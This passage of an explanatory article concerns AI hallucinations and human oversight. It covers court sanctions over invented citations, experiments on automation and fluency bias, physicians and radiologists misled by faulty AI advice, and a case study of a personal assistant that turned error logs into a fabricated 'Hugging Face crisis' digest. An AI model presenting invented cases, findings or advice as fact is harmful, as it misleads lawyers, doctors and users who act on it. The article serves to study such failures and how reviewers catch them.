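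Other courts have imposed milder penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, but still granted part of his motion. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that such filings waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and can harm the reputation of judges falsely credited with invented opinions.

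Some courts now spell out the duty to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a statement verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Signing such a statement does not prove that anyone checked, but it makes it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance later.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

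Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, usually a false citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. An accusation from the other side is not enough. Charlotin also uses his judgment to include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The count includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

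The total cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, but about 0.02% of ten million. The database also omits false citations that nobody noticed, that the parties quietly corrected or that a judge ignored. A rising count could mean that models invent more cases, that more people use the models, or that judges have learned to look for false citations. The count does show that false citations kept appearing long after the first widely reported cases should have warned the profession.

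The outcomes of these cases are also a poor measure of the damage. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits.

### Automation bias and fluent answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a lawyer copies a false citation. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a doctor signs a summary that leaves out a diagnosis.

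Trusting a model can be sensible. If it answers 90% of questions correctly and its user would get 60% right, a user who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best to accept them all. Trust becomes a bias when the user has the knowledge to reject an answer, or could easily get it, but doesn't use it. Experiments with people who know the subject are therefore the most informative about this bias.

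Participants in a 2026 Radboud University study, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, had passed a quiz on the subject but still mostly missed the errors. According to the summary on Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The comparison changes two things at once, so equal ratings have two possible explanations. Participants may have noticed some errors and forgiven them because the text was well written, or they may have noticed so few that accuracy hardly affected their ratings. Most errors went unseen, which favors the second explanation. The quiz also limits the finding, because someone can pass a test on a subject without knowing the particular fact that a chatbot gets wrong. In that case the text doesn't help them spot the error,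 as the audit of Apple's model found.

PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* calls this preference for easily read information fluency bias. Unlike automation bias, it would also favor a fluent human. Both biases can increase trust in a chatbot, and the review article *Why we believe chatbots* argues that users' trust depends on how polished a response is rather than on its accuracy or sources.

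Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was "ridiculously wrong". They think conversation weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgment. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a verification website made participants more skeptical, which is useful only if they become skeptical mainly of false statements.

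The Radboud result does not hold for every subject and every kind of error. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, participants rated true health information as significantly more credible than false information in every format, and the chatbot format did not raise credibility overall. These are average ratings, so many people can still believe a particular false statement.

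Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania studied what people do with an answer, which credibility ratings also don't show. They gave people reasoning and knowledge questions and let them decide whether to consult ChatGPT. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that more than half consulted it and tended to accept its answers even when they were wrong. In the first experiment, people with access to ChatGPT were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not remove the harm from wrong advice.

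With those two figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(25 + 15)). Most users of a good model therefore gain from it on average, although they still act on many of its mistakes.

Wrong AI advice can also make people more confident. PCW Plus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received systematically wrong AI advice gave a third as many right answers but were more than twice as confident in their answers. Few people remember such details, so following the advice was not unreasonable. The added confidence is more worrying, because people who feel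 sure have no reason to check.

### Physicians with faulty advice

Doctors have more training than these participants and more reason to be careful. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

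The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 7.3 to 20.7). These averages cover all six cases, although only three had faulty advice. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

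The trial shows that a course on AI did not protect physicians from AI errors. It cannot show whether they would have done better without AI, because the comparison group also had AI advice, all of it correct. Half of the cases contained an error, which gave the physicians more chances to become suspicious than they would have in ordinary use with a model that seldom fails. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which a written case does not allow.

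Reviewers may resist wrong advice better if they form their own opinion first. Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, once alone and once with advice from an image-analysis model. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This 7% is the human counterpart of the harm rate in self-correction. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make their effects worse.

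### An invented crisis in a daily digest

Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to judge an answer, while users of a personal assistant usually just read what it sends. *When Errors Become Narratives*, published in June 2026, is Wei Wu's study of an assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant has roughly 40 scheduled jobs that collect material, process it with language models and send messages to the user through WhatsApp or Discord.

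Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In four of them, the system turned an internal fault into false but plausible text. The most striking one began with a single malformed character:

1. Every night, a job had a language model extract the main points from about 290 notes, and then had a model look for connections among the results.
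2. One note contained a character that the program could not encode. The request to the model broke off in the middle, and the server returned an error.
3. The program wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its results, so a file meant for extracts from the notes filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The second request told the model to find connections in this file. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about a company that hosts AI models.
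5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis. The model had followed its instructions, but it had only error messages to work from, and it came up with a plausible story to fit them. Changing a few characters in the script to send the error messages to a separate channel was enough to prevent this.

In another incident, the program stored an automatic system alert in the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's privacy settings. Weeks later, Wu found that this kind of change was relevant to a real problem elsewhere in the system, but the model had no grounds for the advice at the time.

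### What the reader found and the audits missed

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The clues were often simple, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived the day before. Wu then set aside half an hour a week for reading the output, with no programming allowed, and found that this continued to detect more failures than the automated checks did.

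The assistant had 4,286 software tests and 827 further automatic checks. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the automatic audits could have done.

| Question about the audits | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the audit in place at the time have prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Would it have given a partial early warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Would the checks added afterwards block at least half of such failures? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

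In 12 of the 15, the audits missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. A person reading a digest can notice that something is odd without a list of possible faults. Once the person has found the fault, a program can check for it every day.

The study included an incident only if the automatic indicators had stayed normal, which excluded failures that the audits stopped. This selection weakens the zero as evidence and raises the share found by a person. The figures show who discovers the failures that automatic checks miss, but not that reading is better than testing in general. The 87% is Wu's judgment about future failures of the same kind, made together with the AI model that had helped build the checks.

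That model, Claude, also helped to classify the incidents and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent reviewer repeated the classification. The study covers one system with an unusually attentive operator, and Wu presents the 70% as an example rather than a constant. It includes only failures that someone noticed before it ended, so the number and duration of any others are unknown.

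The person also missed failures. When the language model behind a weekly review failed, the review fell back on leftover headings and looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. The 60-day failure was in a backup, which produces nothing for anyone to read. Investigating it made matters worse, because the operating system had blocked the tools used and the program recorded their empty results as normal.

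Wu also had a language model criticize the previous day's messages. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had only a sample of the text and wrongly flagged a message as cut short. A model can help with the review, but someone has to check its findings.

### Knowledge, time and volume

Reviewers catch errors most easily when they know the answer independently of the model. Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a research paper, and the summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, which studied poetry workshops about environmental change and did not look at memory. A precise figure such as 27% makes a claim look checked, and Illingworth (2026) admits in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the summary alone would not have revealed the error if the paper had been someone else's.

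Experience helps only in part. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
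| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were good, so those results didn't show who would catch a bad one. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. An organization that replaces experienced staff with juniors who have AI tools might see no drop in quality until the tools fail.

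A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can look it up. Illingworth asks for the original source of every claim and estimates that this takes about two minutes each. At that pace, someone could have looked up all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief in under an hour. Two minutes is enough to find out whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument means reading it. At ten minutes per citation, the longest brief in the study of citation checkers, which had more than 1,000 citations, would take more than four working weeks to check.

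Volume therefore limits what review can achieve. Suppose a model produces $N$ outputs, a careful check takes $t$ minutes, and the reviewer has $T$ minutes. If the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors in the outputs they check, and picks those outputs at random, the share of all errors caught is

$$c\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{T}{Nt}\right)$$

At six minutes per check, a reviewer can check ten summaries in an hour. If $c$ = 80%, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors when there are ten summaries but only 8% when there are 100. Reading faster raises the number checked but lowers $c$. Choosing what to read is a better way to use the hour. In the customer service runs, a person guided by Advani's word-counting classifier would have found about seven times as many false successes as one who checked the same number of runs at random.

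Few organizations know their own value of $c$. Wu found the same problem in software, where 67 automatic checks had run empty commands for months and passed every time. Wu discovered the fault by deliberately breaking something to test a new check and seeing nothing happen. Airports test their security staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A company could plant known errors in the output its reviewers read.

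Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, $c$ is 75%. If they also find 12 real errors in the same texts, the true total is probably about 12/0.75, or 16, so about four remain. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. For example, planting invented cases reveals little about how often reviewers miss a real case that a court has since overruled.
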